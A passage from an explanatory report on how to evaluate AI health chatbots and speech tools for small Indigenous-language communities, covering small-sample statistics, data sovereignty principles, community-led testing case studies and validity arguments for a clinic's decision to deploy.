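| Positive results that are right | 83% | 29% |

The system is equally accurate in both populations, but in the second, most people it refers to a specialist do not have the disease. A remote clinic should therefore estimate the local disease rate before deciding whether it can afford the journeys to specialists.

Rogers and colleagues examined this problem by comparing three conditions in their data, which came from the Strong Heart Study of 12 American Indian tribes. The results for logistic regression, the simplest of their three methods, were:

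| Condition | Participants who had it | Sensitivity | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 38% | 65% | 76% |
| Diabetes | 26% | 45% | 63% |
| Peripheral artery disease | 4% | 2% | 18% |

Rogers and colleagues conclude that AI screening has the same weakness as any other test when a disease is rare. This is true of predictive value, but it does not explain why the model missed nearly everyone with artery disease. If the model had detected artery disease as accurately as high blood pressure, about 17% of its positive results would have been correct, close to the actual 18%, but it would have found 65% of the cases instead of 2%. A lower threshold would probably have found more cases, as with the model that classified everyone as healthy.

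The study also shows how quickly a sample shrinks. Only 94 of the 2,468 participants had artery disease, and each test used a fifth of the participants, so each test included about 19 cases. Rogers and colleagues repeated the split 100 times, which makes the results depend less on any one split but doesn't add patients.

### When half the speakers can take part

One statistical advantage of a very small population is that a test can include a large share of it. Suppose a health service wants to know how many of a language's 400 speakers a voice system understands. It tests 200 speakers chosen at random, and the system understands 80% of them. The ordinary margin of error is 5.5 points. The finite-population correction multiplies this by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population and n the sample. In this case the correction is √(200/399), or 0.71, so the margin falls to 3.9 points.

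To guarantee a margin of error of 5 points, the service would need to test 385 people from a large population but only 197 of these 400. If it tested all 400, there would be no sampling error.

The correction applies only to conclusions about the people who speak the language now, not to conclusions about the questions they might ask, which have no fixed number, or about children who learn the language later. It also assumes a random sample, and two hundred volunteers who live near the clinic may not represent speakers who live upriver.

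### Borrowing evidence from other groups

Researchers can also add evidence from elsewhere, and each way of doing so depends on an assumption about how the community resembles other groups.

**Hierarchical models** combine a language's own result with those of similar languages. Suppose a chatbot answers 15 of 25 questions correctly in Shipibo-Konibo, or 60%, with a standard error of 9.8 points. In related languages it averages 80%, and their true scores typically differ from that average by 5 points. The hierarchical model gives the Shipibo-Konibo result a weight of 5² / (5² + 9.8²), or 21%, and the average the remaining 79%, for a combined estimate of 76%. With 400 Shipibo-Konibo questions and the same 60% score, the estimate would be 64%.

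This helps if Shipibo-Konibo differs from the other languages only about as much as they differ from one another. If the chatbot was trained on far less text in Shipibo-Konibo, the true score may be 60%. The combined estimate would then be 16 points too high, and its range of 67% to 85% would not include the true score.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations, which researchers often drop or merge into "other". *DEPART* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to compare AI performance across languages, many of which have only one result per benchmark. The estimates depend heavily on which languages are treated as similar. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) suggests that languages with similar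 numbers of speakers may be a better match than languages with similar grammar. That would fit the tests in which models understood Quechua far better than Shipibo-Konibo, which has far fewer speakers.

**Reweighting** uses results from the majority but gives more weight to people who resemble the community. Suppose a tool detects a disease in 90% of younger patients who have it and 70% of older ones. If 20% of the community's patients with the disease are older, the tool's expected sensitivity there is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. This assumes that the tool works equally well for patients of the same age in the community and elsewhere. If the community clinic's camera takes darker pictures and the tool finds only 65% of cases, the calculation will still give 86%, and adding more majority data will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

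Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a trial's results to a new population. *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses* (2021) describes fitting one statistical model to several subgroups when some are too small to model separately. This works if the patient characteristics in the model have nearly the same effect in each subgroup.

**Combining human and AI labels** uses a small sample graded by people to correct a large one graded by an AI judge. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 2,000 answers. Speakers and the judge then both grade another 100 answers, of which the speakers accept 78 and the judge accepts 88. The judge's acceptance rate is about 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80%.

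Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This limit holds however many answers the judge grades. In the Japanese example from the joint government test, r² was about 0.45, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts could have been as informative as at most 182 human labels alone. When the judge agrees with people less often than the tested model succeeds, the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

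The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors in both samples. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes this assumption by treating the samples as draws from one population. If all the speakers who grade answers come from one village, the correction may be wrong for a dialect that the judge understands less well. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), a correction made for one chatbot may also not suit another. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shares human labels between related tasks but estimates each task separately. This could help a community that can label only a few answers on each subject.

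None of these methods can correct for a difference that nobody has measured, but a small local sample can often reveal a large one. In the reweighting example, the clinic could try the tool on 30 patients known to have the disease. If the true sensitivity were 86%, the tool would detect 20 or fewer of them less than 1% of the time. Detecting so few would therefore be a good reason to reject the 86% estimate, though it would not give a precise measure of the sensitivity.

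### Results that can identify a patient

Testing a large share of a small population makes the results more precise but also makes people easier to identify. If half of a language's 400 speakers take part, a guess that a particular speaker took part has a 50% chance of being right. A table showing that a suicide-risk model flagged one of the two women over 70 in a village would reveal a lot about both.

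Removing names may not be enough to keep a speaker anonymous. One of the languages Liu and colleagues studied is a critically endangered North American language they call only "Language H". All of its recordings come from one elder, a woman who tells traditional stories and anecdotes from her own life. Leaving out her name and the name of the language would not stop her neighbours from recognising her voice.

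A clinic can protect people's privacy by merging small categories or withholding their results, but this may hide the failures it was looking for. It could instead publish a broad result and let the community's own health workers see the details. Adding random noise to the figures, a common protection in large datasets, is less suitable for small ones because a change of three people hardly matters in a count of 3,000 but can make a count of six useless.

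### Whose population sets the standard?

Researchers usually plan a study around the whole population and then see what the results show about minorities. In a random sample of 1,000 people from a country that is 5% Indigenous, only about 50 will be Indigenous. If a system works for 80% of each group, the margin of error will be 11 percentage points for Indigenous people and 2.5 for everyone else. Māori researchers have proposed a different aim, *mana whakamārama*, or equal explanatory power. *Towards Effective Māori Health Monitoring* (McLeod, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sampling enough Māori to get results as precise as those for non-Māori. In the example above, sampling 500 people from each group would make both margins 3.5 points.

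Even when a trial recruits equal numbers from two groups, each group may be too small to analyze alone. A New Zealand trial of a combined heart pill, described in *Recruiting equal numbers of indigenous and non-indigenous participants*, had an 89% chance of detecting the expected effects with all 500 participants, but a 62% to 69% chance with the 250 Māori participants alone. Recruiting Māori participants was also slower, with each nurse enrolling an average of four Māori or eight non-Māori participants a month.

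The majority can also affect a result through the weights in an average. To compare death rates between groups of different ages, statisticians calculate the rate each group would have with the same "standard" mix of ages. In *Age standardisation*, Robson, Purdie and colleagues (2007) calculated Māori death rates for 1996–2000 with different standards. The rate was 490 per 100,000 with the Māori population as the standard and 1,013 with the World Health Organization's standard, which has an older mix of ages. Injuries and other external causes were the third most common cause of death with the Māori standard but the fifth with the WHO standard. *Reflection on modern methods* found a similar effect for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, whose 2016 rate was 418 or 908 depending on the standard.

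An AI system's overall score also depends on how much weight each topic gets. A chatbot that is weak on pregnancy and strong on dementia will score higher if topics are weighted by how often an older majority asks about them than if they are weighted by how often a young Indigenous population does. A clinic can weight the results by how often its own patients ask about each topic.

Some Māori object to comparisons with Pākehā, New Zealanders of European descent, because these can imply that Māori should aim for a Pākehā standard. McLeod and colleagues reply that the comparisons show whether the health system is meeting its obligations to Māori, and that the problem is how people present them. They are more concerned that New Zealand's health data misclassify many Māori as non-Māori, and that one newer dataset leaves out many people who have not recently used a health service. An AI test that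 used these data would put some Māori results in the wrong group and miss people who struggle to get care.

Quiroz de la Sierra sets out a 16-step method for building what he calls an Indigenous statistical space, in which Indigenous people help decide what to measure, how to analyse it and what the results mean. The idea draws on *Indigenous Statistics*, in which Walter, Andersen and colleagues object to treating population statistics about Indigenous peoples as straightforward, transparent numbers. In his example, Indigenous young people in California chose 17 possible predictors of suicidal thoughts from an existing school survey, and a statistical model kept ten. One of the ten was whether a student ate breakfast, which the project interpreted as a sign of the family's economic stability rather than a personal habit. After discussing which errors were more acceptable, the young people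 prioritised avoiding missed cases over avoiding false alarms.

The model's AUC was 0.87, but Quiroz de la Sierra does not claim that the method makes models more accurate. The method also cannot make up for missing data. The survey had no questions about ties to land or cultural practices, which are important in the theory of well-being the young people chose. The survey included 2,609 Indigenous students, but they came from many tribes, and the analysis could not estimate how the results differed between tribes.

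## Who decides what is tested and who controls the test data?

The Indigenous young people in California could choose among a survey's questions but could not add their own. Indigenous data sovereignty would give a people authority over the questions, the analysis and what happens to the data. Supporters claim that communities have a right to this control and that it produces more accurate tests. The first claim does not depend on the second. There is fair evidence that local speakers catch failures that outsiders miss, but much less evidence that they need control of the test to do so.

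### What the main instruments ask of a test builder

In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, Khan, Bear and colleagues (2026) distinguish privacy, which protects information from misuse, from sovereignty, which gives a people collective authority over how anyone collects, uses and keeps its data. They argue that developers should apply the main Indigenous rights instruments to evaluating AI models as well as to collecting data.

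The best known is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including medicines, knowledge of plants and oral traditions. A test question about a Shipibo-Konibo plant remedy could easily involve such knowledge.

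Other articles call for free, prior and informed consent, for example before a state adopts laws or administrative measures that affect Indigenous peoples. The Declaration does not mention AI tests, but its standard is easy to apply to one:

- **Free:** The clinic's funding does not depend on the community's agreement.
- **Prior:** The community decides before anyone collects patients' questions.
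- **Informed:** It knows who will see the questions and whether a company could train on them.
- **Consent:** It can say no.

TKRI, a research institute at New Zealand's University of Waikato, points out in its guidelines that the Declaration supports these rights but creates no direct way to enforce them (TKRI, 2024). Binding duties have to come from elsewhere, such as national law or a contract.

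Two shorter sets of principles, CARE and OCAP, deal specifically with data. An international Indigenous network published the CARE principles in 2019, and First Nations in Canada developed OCAP in the 1990s. The table shows how both apply to a set of Shipibo-Konibo health questions.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| CARE: Collective benefit | The community gains from the test, for instance by learning which chatbot to avoid |
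| CARE: Authority to control | A body that the community recognises approves the topics and any later use |
| CARE: Responsibility | Testers explain the results locally and help people learn to run the next test |
| CARE: Ethics | Testers consider harm to the community at every stage, including harm from publishing the results |
| OCAP: Ownership | The community owns the questions and answers collectively |
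| OCAP: Control | It has the final say on design, grading and publication |
| OCAP: Access | It can see all the data about itself and decide who else may |
| OCAP: Possession | It keeps the files itself or chooses who keeps them |

Possession of the test data may matter most in practice, because a community that legally owns a test cannot withdraw it if the only copy is on a developer's server. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes a stricter arrangement by Āhau, a Māori technology company. Families use its app to record their ancestry. Āhau keeps no copy of the encrypted records, which stay on the families' own devices or on a computer that their kinship group runs.

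OCAP is specific to First Nations and does not automatically apply even to Inuit or Métis people in Canada. A test builder in Peru could use it as a checklist but would still have to ask Shipibo-Konibo organisations what rules they want.

### When one person's consent is not enough

Researchers usually ask each participant to sign a consent form. Suppose the patient in the Peruvian Amazon lets testers use her question about the plant remedy, and the question describes how her grandmother prepares it. She can consent to the use of her own words, but the preparation may be the shared knowledge of a family or a whole people. Removing her name protects her identity but not the recipe. If the testers publish the question, companies can copy the recipe, and neither she nor her community can take it back.

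*Whakapapa*, or genealogical knowledge, raises the same problem. Māori widely consider it sacred. It includes ancestry and DNA data, and one person's DNA reveals something about relatives who never agreed to share theirs. Kukutai adds that individual data rights do little to stop technology companies from drawing conclusions about whole groups. New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy.

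Sometimes a recorded speaker has died and can't be asked how the recording may be used. The US Library of Congress has wax-cylinder recordings of the Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, made in 1890. The recordings now carry Traditional Knowledge labels, digital tags through which a community states where material comes from and how others may use it. The labels have no legal force, but similar labels on a test set would at least show a developer what the community had agreed to.

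A test that draws on knowledge a community shares needs consent from both the speaker and the community. Testers can often leave out the sensitive part. For example, to check whether a chatbot warns that a plant may interact with blood pressure tablets, they need to name the plant but don't need to explain how people prepare it.

### Four ways to share control

The table compares four projects that give communities some control. Vavanagi documents a language and Baby Coming You Ready is a health programme, so neither is a chatbot test, but both involve the same decisions.

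| Project | Who chose the questions or data | Who graded | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media, New Zealand | Its own Māori language and data specialists | The specialists, together with an automatic error rate | Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five tribes |
| Samiksha, India (pilot) | Five civil-society groups suggested topics, and 15 paid speakers wrote the questions | 23 paid speakers, with two AI judges for comparison | Karya, a data company, collected the data; the paper's main text names no owner |
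| Vavanagi, Papua New Guinea | Members of the Hula community | Reviewers led by elders | The community |
| Baby Coming You Ready, Western Australia | Aboriginal women, Elders, researchers and health workers designed the assessment | The model's predictions were compared with mothers' scores on a distress questionnaire | Researchers analysed de-identified records and say that access should be under Aboriginal-led governance |

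### Te Hiku Media can stop a release

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that built its own speech recogniser, controls the data used to test it. The broadcaster's engineers examine the word error rate of each new version while its language specialists read the transcripts, and the two groups then meet to decide whether the version is ready (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*).

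One version tended to lose text when a second person began speaking. The specialists built a 60-minute test from radio news segments that switched between a presenter and interviewees. A new version mostly fixed the problem and had a lower word error rate, but the specialists found it handled their own dialect worse than before. Many speakers in the Far North pronounce "wh" as "h" but still write "wh". The new version sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense.

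The specialists held the version back until the team had fixed the dialect problem. They tolerated another new error, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English training data had caused the dialect problem. The team added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed languages. These additions solved the problem and lowered the error rate further.

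Te Hiku controls outside use of its language tools through its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who wants to connect software to the tools must sign a binding agreement. According to Kukutai, the agreement prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori language data. An outside tester would therefore probably need separate permission to transcribe recordings with the tools for a new Māori test set.

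Data agreements can also require testing. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, has published conditions for the use of one set of recordings. They rule out any reuse the parties have not agreed to, and call for a review of how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it can't stop a company that has copied Māori speech from somewhere else.

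### Samiksha starts with local questions

Samiksha is a project by Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI. The researchers began its health pilot, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, by interviewing five civil-society groups. The groups had little time to write questions or grade answers, so the researchers asked only for short conversations. From these, they developed eight health themes and four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

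Speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. One woman who had given birth by caesarean asked about the risks of a vaginal birth next time, now that everyone was telling her to have another child. Another question asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue. The groups wanted chatbots to ask for missing details and consider a patient's family situation, which a test of medical facts alone would not measure.

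CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives an example of why the choice of criteria matters. A woman writes in mixed Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her and that she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English, citing the relevant law and explaining how to apply to a magistrate. A legal expert might accept this answer, but it ignores what she asked for. An answer informed by a helpline counsellor offers her a confidential number to call first.

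The project has since grown to 11 languages. CIP reports more than 25,000 questions in six subject areas, while Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports over 20,000 in four. By either count, the project is far too large for a small Indigenous community to copy.

The pilot's question writers were also a narrow sample of the people the test was meant to represent. All were between 19 and 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had studied at university. Questions about old age came from younger people. The researchers' examples also influenced the questions. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites.

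### Elders and mothers as authorities

Hula is a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform where 77 people have translated text between English and Hula, producing over 12,000 sentence pairs. Elders lead the review. According to an article in The Conversation to which Olewale contributed, community members built the platform with AI coding tools and hope to collect enough data for a translation app. They could set aside some of the pairs to test the app, and the community would then control both the app and its test. But if most of the pairs began as English sentences, the test would have the usual gaps of a translated test.

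In Western Australia, the Baby Coming You Ready programme replaces standard mental health screening for pregnant women and new mothers. Aboriginal women had said they felt judged by the standard questions and feared that services would take their children. The new assessment uses pictures and Aboriginal voices, and covers strengths as well as worries. A panel of Elders, Indigenous midwives and other health professionals guides the programme.

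Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI*, used answers from 288 mothers to build a model that predicts distress. Aboriginal women had helped write the questions, but a statistical method reduced the 345 variables to 31, and the programme's research team and health practitioners chose the final 20 that the model would use.

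The Western Australian Aboriginal Health Ethics Committee approved the study, and each mother could choose whether to share her data for research. The paper is less specific about who would control the model in future, and mostly sets out what Aboriginal-led governance should do. The data did not record which of the six sites each mother attended, so nobody can use them to check whether the model works equally well at every site, and a community cannot learn how reliable the predictions are for its own mothers.

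### Does community control make a test more accurate?

Te Hiku provides the best evidence that it can. The word error rate had improved, so a tester who looked only at that number would have released a model that misspelled the local dialect. The specialists noticed the misspellings because they knew how people in the Far North speak and write. This is one case, described by Te Hiku itself, but the error and the correction are specific enough to be convincing.

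Samiksha shows that the choice of grader can change the result. Speakers preferred Qwen3, a Chinese model, while GPT-4o as a judge preferred Sarvam-M, an Indian one. Each AI judge's scores correlated at only about 0.13 with the speakers' scores, compared with about 0.40 between the two AI judges.

This does not prove that the speakers were right. The questions had no answer key, and the speakers said they found accuracy hard to judge. The AI judges also gave nearly everything high marks, which tends to lower a correlation. CIP says experts later reviewed a sample of the speakers' judgements in the larger project and agreed with them, but gives no figures.

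The perinatal model offers a weaker hint. Its third most influential predictor, after self-blame and loneliness, was a mother's sense that she makes her family proud, which a conventional screening questionnaire might leave out. But Wang and colleagues did not compare the model with one that lacked such questions, so its AUC of 0.93 can't show how much the questions helped. The researchers also chose the predictors before separating the training and test data, which can make a model look better than it is.

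*Wikibench (2024)* tested a system that lets Wikipedia editors build evaluation data for AI tools used on the site. The editors' labels reflected the consensus of a wider group of editors. Most Wikipedia editors are used to settling disagreements in writing, so the method might work less well in other communities, including Indigenous ones.

Most of this evidence supports local participation rather than local control. A developer could hire the same speakers, ask them to write and grade the questions, and keep all the data. Local control would also let the community act on what the speakers find. If hired graders had reported the *whakamua* error, the developer could still have released the model.

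Control can also create a conflict of interest. Te Hiku both builds its recogniser and decides whether it is good enough, as commercial developers do. An outside check would be useful for both. Researchers could measure the effect of control by giving two teams the same budget and equally skilled speakers, with the developer in charge of one team and the community in charge of the other. They could then record the failures that patients encounter and count how many each team had already found.

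Supporters of data sovereignty claim that a people has authority over its shared knowledge, similar to a patient's authority to refuse a medical examination however accurate it is. This claim would apply even if the developer's team did better at testing.

### Should the test questions be public?

Anyone can check a public test. The Icelandic researchers found so many faulty items because they could read the questions. Participants in *Wikibench* also said people need to see the data before they can trust the results.

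AI companies train models on text from the web, so a published test may end up in the training data. A model can then score well by repeating answers from that data, without becoming any more useful to patients. Publication can also expose knowledge that a community wants to keep private.

As a compromise, a community can publish a sample of its test questions and keep the rest private. Suppose it has 300 health questions and publishes 50. If a chatbot gives no harmful answers to the 250 private questions, its true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 1.2%, compared with 1.0% if all 300 had stayed private. The community loses little precision, and outsiders can judge the quality of the sample. The community could also let an independent reviewer read the private questions on the community's own computer.

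Testing a commercial chatbot makes secrecy harder, because the questions have to go to the company's servers. The community would need the company to agree not to keep the questions or train on them. Without that agreement, the community could assume that the questions are no longer secret and write new ones for the next test. Testing a model that runs on the community's own computer avoids this problem, but patients may use a different model.

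### The right to refuse

Consent requires a real option to refuse. A community might refuse a test because it does not trust the company, because the questions would reveal sacred knowledge, or because it does not want the tool. Khan and colleagues cite New Zealand's Ministry of Health, which noted that funding other programmes may sometimes reduce inequities more than new technology would. For example, a village without a nurse could reasonably ask for one instead of helping to test a chatbot.

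Not every community shares outsiders' concern about its language. Devpolicy's *They don't see a problem* (2026) collects accounts from Papua New Guinea. In one, a linguist suggested to speakers of Kuot that their language was about to die, and most calmly agreed. People who feel this way may see little point in spending their free time writing test questions in the language.

However, a community that refuses a test may still be exposed to the tool, because a health ministry may buy it anyway and patients can open a chatbot on their own phones. The community would then face the risks without knowing how large they are. A clinic considering a system can treat the lack of a local test as a reason not to use it. This doesn't stop people from using chatbots they already have, so a community that dislikes the technology may still want to test it and warn its members about what it gets wrong.

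### Who does the work?

Testing can place a heavy burden on a few people. Vavanagi has four reviewers for its 12,000 sentence pairs. If they split the pairs evenly and spend a minute checking each one, each reviewer would work about 50 hours. In a small Indigenous community, the health workers best able to write medical questions may also be the only ones available to treat patients.

Samiksha's pilot paid speakers 10 rupees for each question they wrote and 20 for each evaluation. Someone who wrote 50 questions earned 500 rupees, or about US$6. The five civil-society groups received nothing, although the researchers plan to pay such groups in future. Fair pay makes the work less exploitative, but a small community still has few speakers to do it, so it may have to test only the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm.

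Some of the work can also distress the people who do it. *Pariksha* (2024), an earlier Indian project, collected 90,000 human evaluations but used AI judges for safety, citing ethical concerns about giving that task to Karya's workers. This spares workers from reading harmful text but leaves safety evaluation to judges that can miss half the failures, as the one in the Japanese test did.

### Who speaks for a community?

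Communities disagree about what counts as a good answer, so a chatbot could pass one group's test and fail another's. In Samiksha, one civil-society group favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic, answers that directed patients to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

Māori also disagree about who should own data. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) argues that discussions of data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of property, and proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. Te Hiku answers to five Far North tribes. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works for a national forum of tribal leaders, has issued its own AI safeguards. Neither body automatically represents Māori who have little connection to a tribe, as may be the case for a teenager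 in Auckland.

Age can divide a community too. Young Hula people are moving towards Tok Pisin, a national language of Papua New Guinea. Elders can judge traditional Hula well, but they might give lower scores to the mixed speech that a young patient would use with a chatbot.

Different decisions about a test may need different people. Those responsible for plant knowledge could decide whether a remedy appears in it, while young speakers judge whether a chatbot understands them. Testers can also record disagreements among graders instead of only the majority vote. If seven of ten graders accept an answer about contraception and the three who reject it are the only young women in the group, a majority vote would approve an answer that may fail the patients most likely to ask.

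## What must a local re-evaluation include to count as valid evidence?

Test results justify using a system only if they support every step from the score to the decision, no matter who controls the test. Suppose graders judge a chatbot's answers acceptable for 190 of 200 questions from Shipibo-Konibo speakers. Before letting patients use it, a clinic in the Peruvian Amazon also needs evidence that the graders were right, that the questions resemble what patients ask, that the chatbot works as well in the waiting room as in the test, and that it does less harm than present care. The more damage a mistake could do, the more evidence each step needs.

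### What is a validity argument?

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity belongs to what people conclude from test scores and what they do as a result, not to the test questions. For example, a mathematics exam may be a good basis for placing students in classes but a bad one for judging their teachers. For Messick, whether a conclusion also holds for another group or setting is always an empirical question.

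*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly, defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Strong evidence for one claim behind an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence for the others. Developers have to supply evidence for the uses they recommend, but whoever uses the test is ultimately responsible for judging that evidence in their own setting.

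Some theorists object that this definition mixes up what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) defends the definition, arguing that a test's purpose already shapes its design, so nobody can judge the test without knowing its purpose. The dispute makes little difference to the clinic, which needs both an accurate test and a good reason to act on the result.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned the idea into a procedure for stating each claim that leads from the score to the decision and then checking the claims one by one. The table applies his four steps to the score of 190 out of 200.

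| Step | What the clinic assumes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 190 answers really were acceptable | The graders missed a wrong dose |
| Generalisation | Similar questions would give a similar result | Three people wrote all 200 questions |
| Extrapolation | Patients would get similar answers in the clinic | Testers typed their questions, but patients speak, often in a noisy room |
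| Decision | A 95% success rate is good enough to start | The ten bad answers include two missed emergencies |

Messick also describes two general threats to validity, and one test can have both. A test can be too narrow, like a health test for the Amazon with no questions about plant remedies. Scores can also depend on something irrelevant, such as stiff wording or a grammatical clue in a translated question.

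### Few AI benchmarks come with one

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. A system that scores well on Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but its score is weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. An imperfect test can still support a modest claim, so the clinic could use English medical scores to rule out weak chatbots before testing the rest.

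Users of most benchmarks must do much of this work themselves. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

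In culturally responsive evaluation, which grew out of work by Hood, Kirkhart and Hopson on evaluating programmes, evaluators also ask whom a result is valid for. Zahra and colleagues used this approach for their SimpleQA audit and treat participation by the affected people as a requirement of validity. This requirement seems right for claims that a system is safe but too strong for claims that it is dangerous. An outsider who finds no failures may not have known what to look for, but if an outside pharmacist sees a chatbot recommend an adult dose for a baby, the failure is real regardless of who took part in the test.

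### Four claims about the clinic's chatbot

The clinic needs evidence for at least four claims before it lets a chatbot answer the patient who asked about her plant remedy and her blood pressure tablets.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| It understands patients' speech | Patients of different ages and from different villages ask questions aloud, and speakers check whether the chatbot understood each one | A low error rate on recordings of people reading aloud, or a good score in Spanish |
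| Its advice is correct there | Clinicians and local health workers grade its answers to questions that patients have really asked | A high HealthBench score, or approval by an AI judge that nobody has checked in Shipibo-Konibo |
| It recognises local emergencies | It spots cases such as snakebite from patients' own descriptions and sends them to the right place | A high average score on a test with hardly any emergencies |
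| Harm is rarer than with present care | A trial compares serious errors among similar patients with and without the chatbot | A low error rate with nothing to compare it to, or satisfied patients |

The right answer in an emergency depends on local services as well as medicine. Serrao and colleagues describe a programme in the western Brazilian Amazon that moved antivenom from hospitals to Indigenous primary care. Patients became 4.5 times as likely to receive it within six hours of a bite. A chatbot's advice to travel to the hospital would be right before such a change but could delay treatment afterwards, even though neither the chatbot nor the language has changed.

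The fourth claim also depends on what help patients have now. This might be a nurse who speaks Shipibo-Konibo, a relative who interprets badly, or no help until the next boat arrives. A chatbot that gives harmful advice in 3% of its answers would be much worse than a good nurse, but could be better than a bad interpreter.

### Agree on the use and the harms

The clinic and the community should first agree on who will use the chatbot, for what, and which errors matter most. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating the intended interpretation, the population, the testing procedure and the decision before relying on a difference in scores. The clinic's statement could fit on one page: adults ask about medicines and symptoms by voice, a nurse is in the building, and a single missed emergency in the test rules the chatbot out. The clinic should set such limits before it sees any results, because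 it may otherwise be tempted to choose limits that its preferred chatbot meets.

A list of harms drawn up by the national government or a university may not suit the community. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) classifies any support for regional separatism as unsafe, along with instructions for supernatural practices that science has not verified. An Indigenous people seeking autonomy might reject the first rule. The second could penalise a chatbot for accurately describing a healing ritual when asked.

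### Choose and write the questions

The clinic can next look for existing questions, such as translated items on common medicines, and ask speakers to reject those that are wrong or irrelevant. It should also check whether chatbots' results on these items predict their results on its own patients' questions. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) describes a larger version of this check, which compares a model's performance on exam questions and on real patient records. The clinic could give three chatbots 50 translated questions and 50 from patients. If one did well on the translated questions but badly on the patients' questions, the translated questions would be poor evidence for the decision.

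Local people then write new questions to fill the gaps. For this clinic, these would cover plant remedies, the medicines it stocks, and emergencies described in patients' own words. They should also include harmless questions that sound alarming, to catch unjustified refusals.

Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 questions about Indonesian culture, then used an AI model to help expand the set to 1,042, checking the results by hand. This takes less work than writing every question, but generated questions tend to resemble the examples they came from, so they add less information than the same number of separately written ones. The method also needs a model that writes the language well, which the clinic probably does not have.

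### Check the graders and test the whole product

Two Shipibo-Konibo speakers should grade the answers separately, as they would when checking an AI judge, and a clinician should judge the medical content. If no clinician speaks the language, one speaker can translate the answers and another can check the translation.

The clinic should then test the whole system the patient will use, including the microphone, speech recogniser, chatbot and spoken reply. Suppose the system transcribes 95% of questions correctly, gives good advice on 95% of those, and delivers 95% of that advice in words the patient understands. Only about 86% of questions would then lead to good advice that the patient understands (0.95³), even though each part would score 95% when tested separately.

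Published evaluations seldom check what users understand from an answer and plan to do about it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% measured technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and 15% combined the two. In a clinic, a tester could ask each patient what she plans to do after using the chatbot. If it told her to stop taking a remedy and she plans to stop taking her tablets instead, the product failed even though its written answer was right.

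### Run a limited trial

In a limited trial, a nurse could read each of the chatbot's answers before the patient does. If few answers need correction, patients could use the chatbot directly for a short list of subjects, with a rule for when to stop. To compare it with current care, the clinic could alternate weeks with and without the chatbot and have clinicians review the outcomes without knowing which week each patient came.

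A single clinic will struggle to prove the fourth claim in this way. For example, reliably detecting a drop in serious errors from 4 to 2 per 100 consultations would take about 1,140 consultations of each kind. At 50 consultations a week, both sets would take most of a year. Several clinics could pool their results, or the clinic could keep the nurse's check and claim only that the chatbot helps her answer questions.

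### Monitor it and re-test after each update

To count failures, the clinic should review a random sample of conversations, with patients' consent, and follow up on what happened. Complaints are a poor measure because a patient who gets a wrong answer may never find out.

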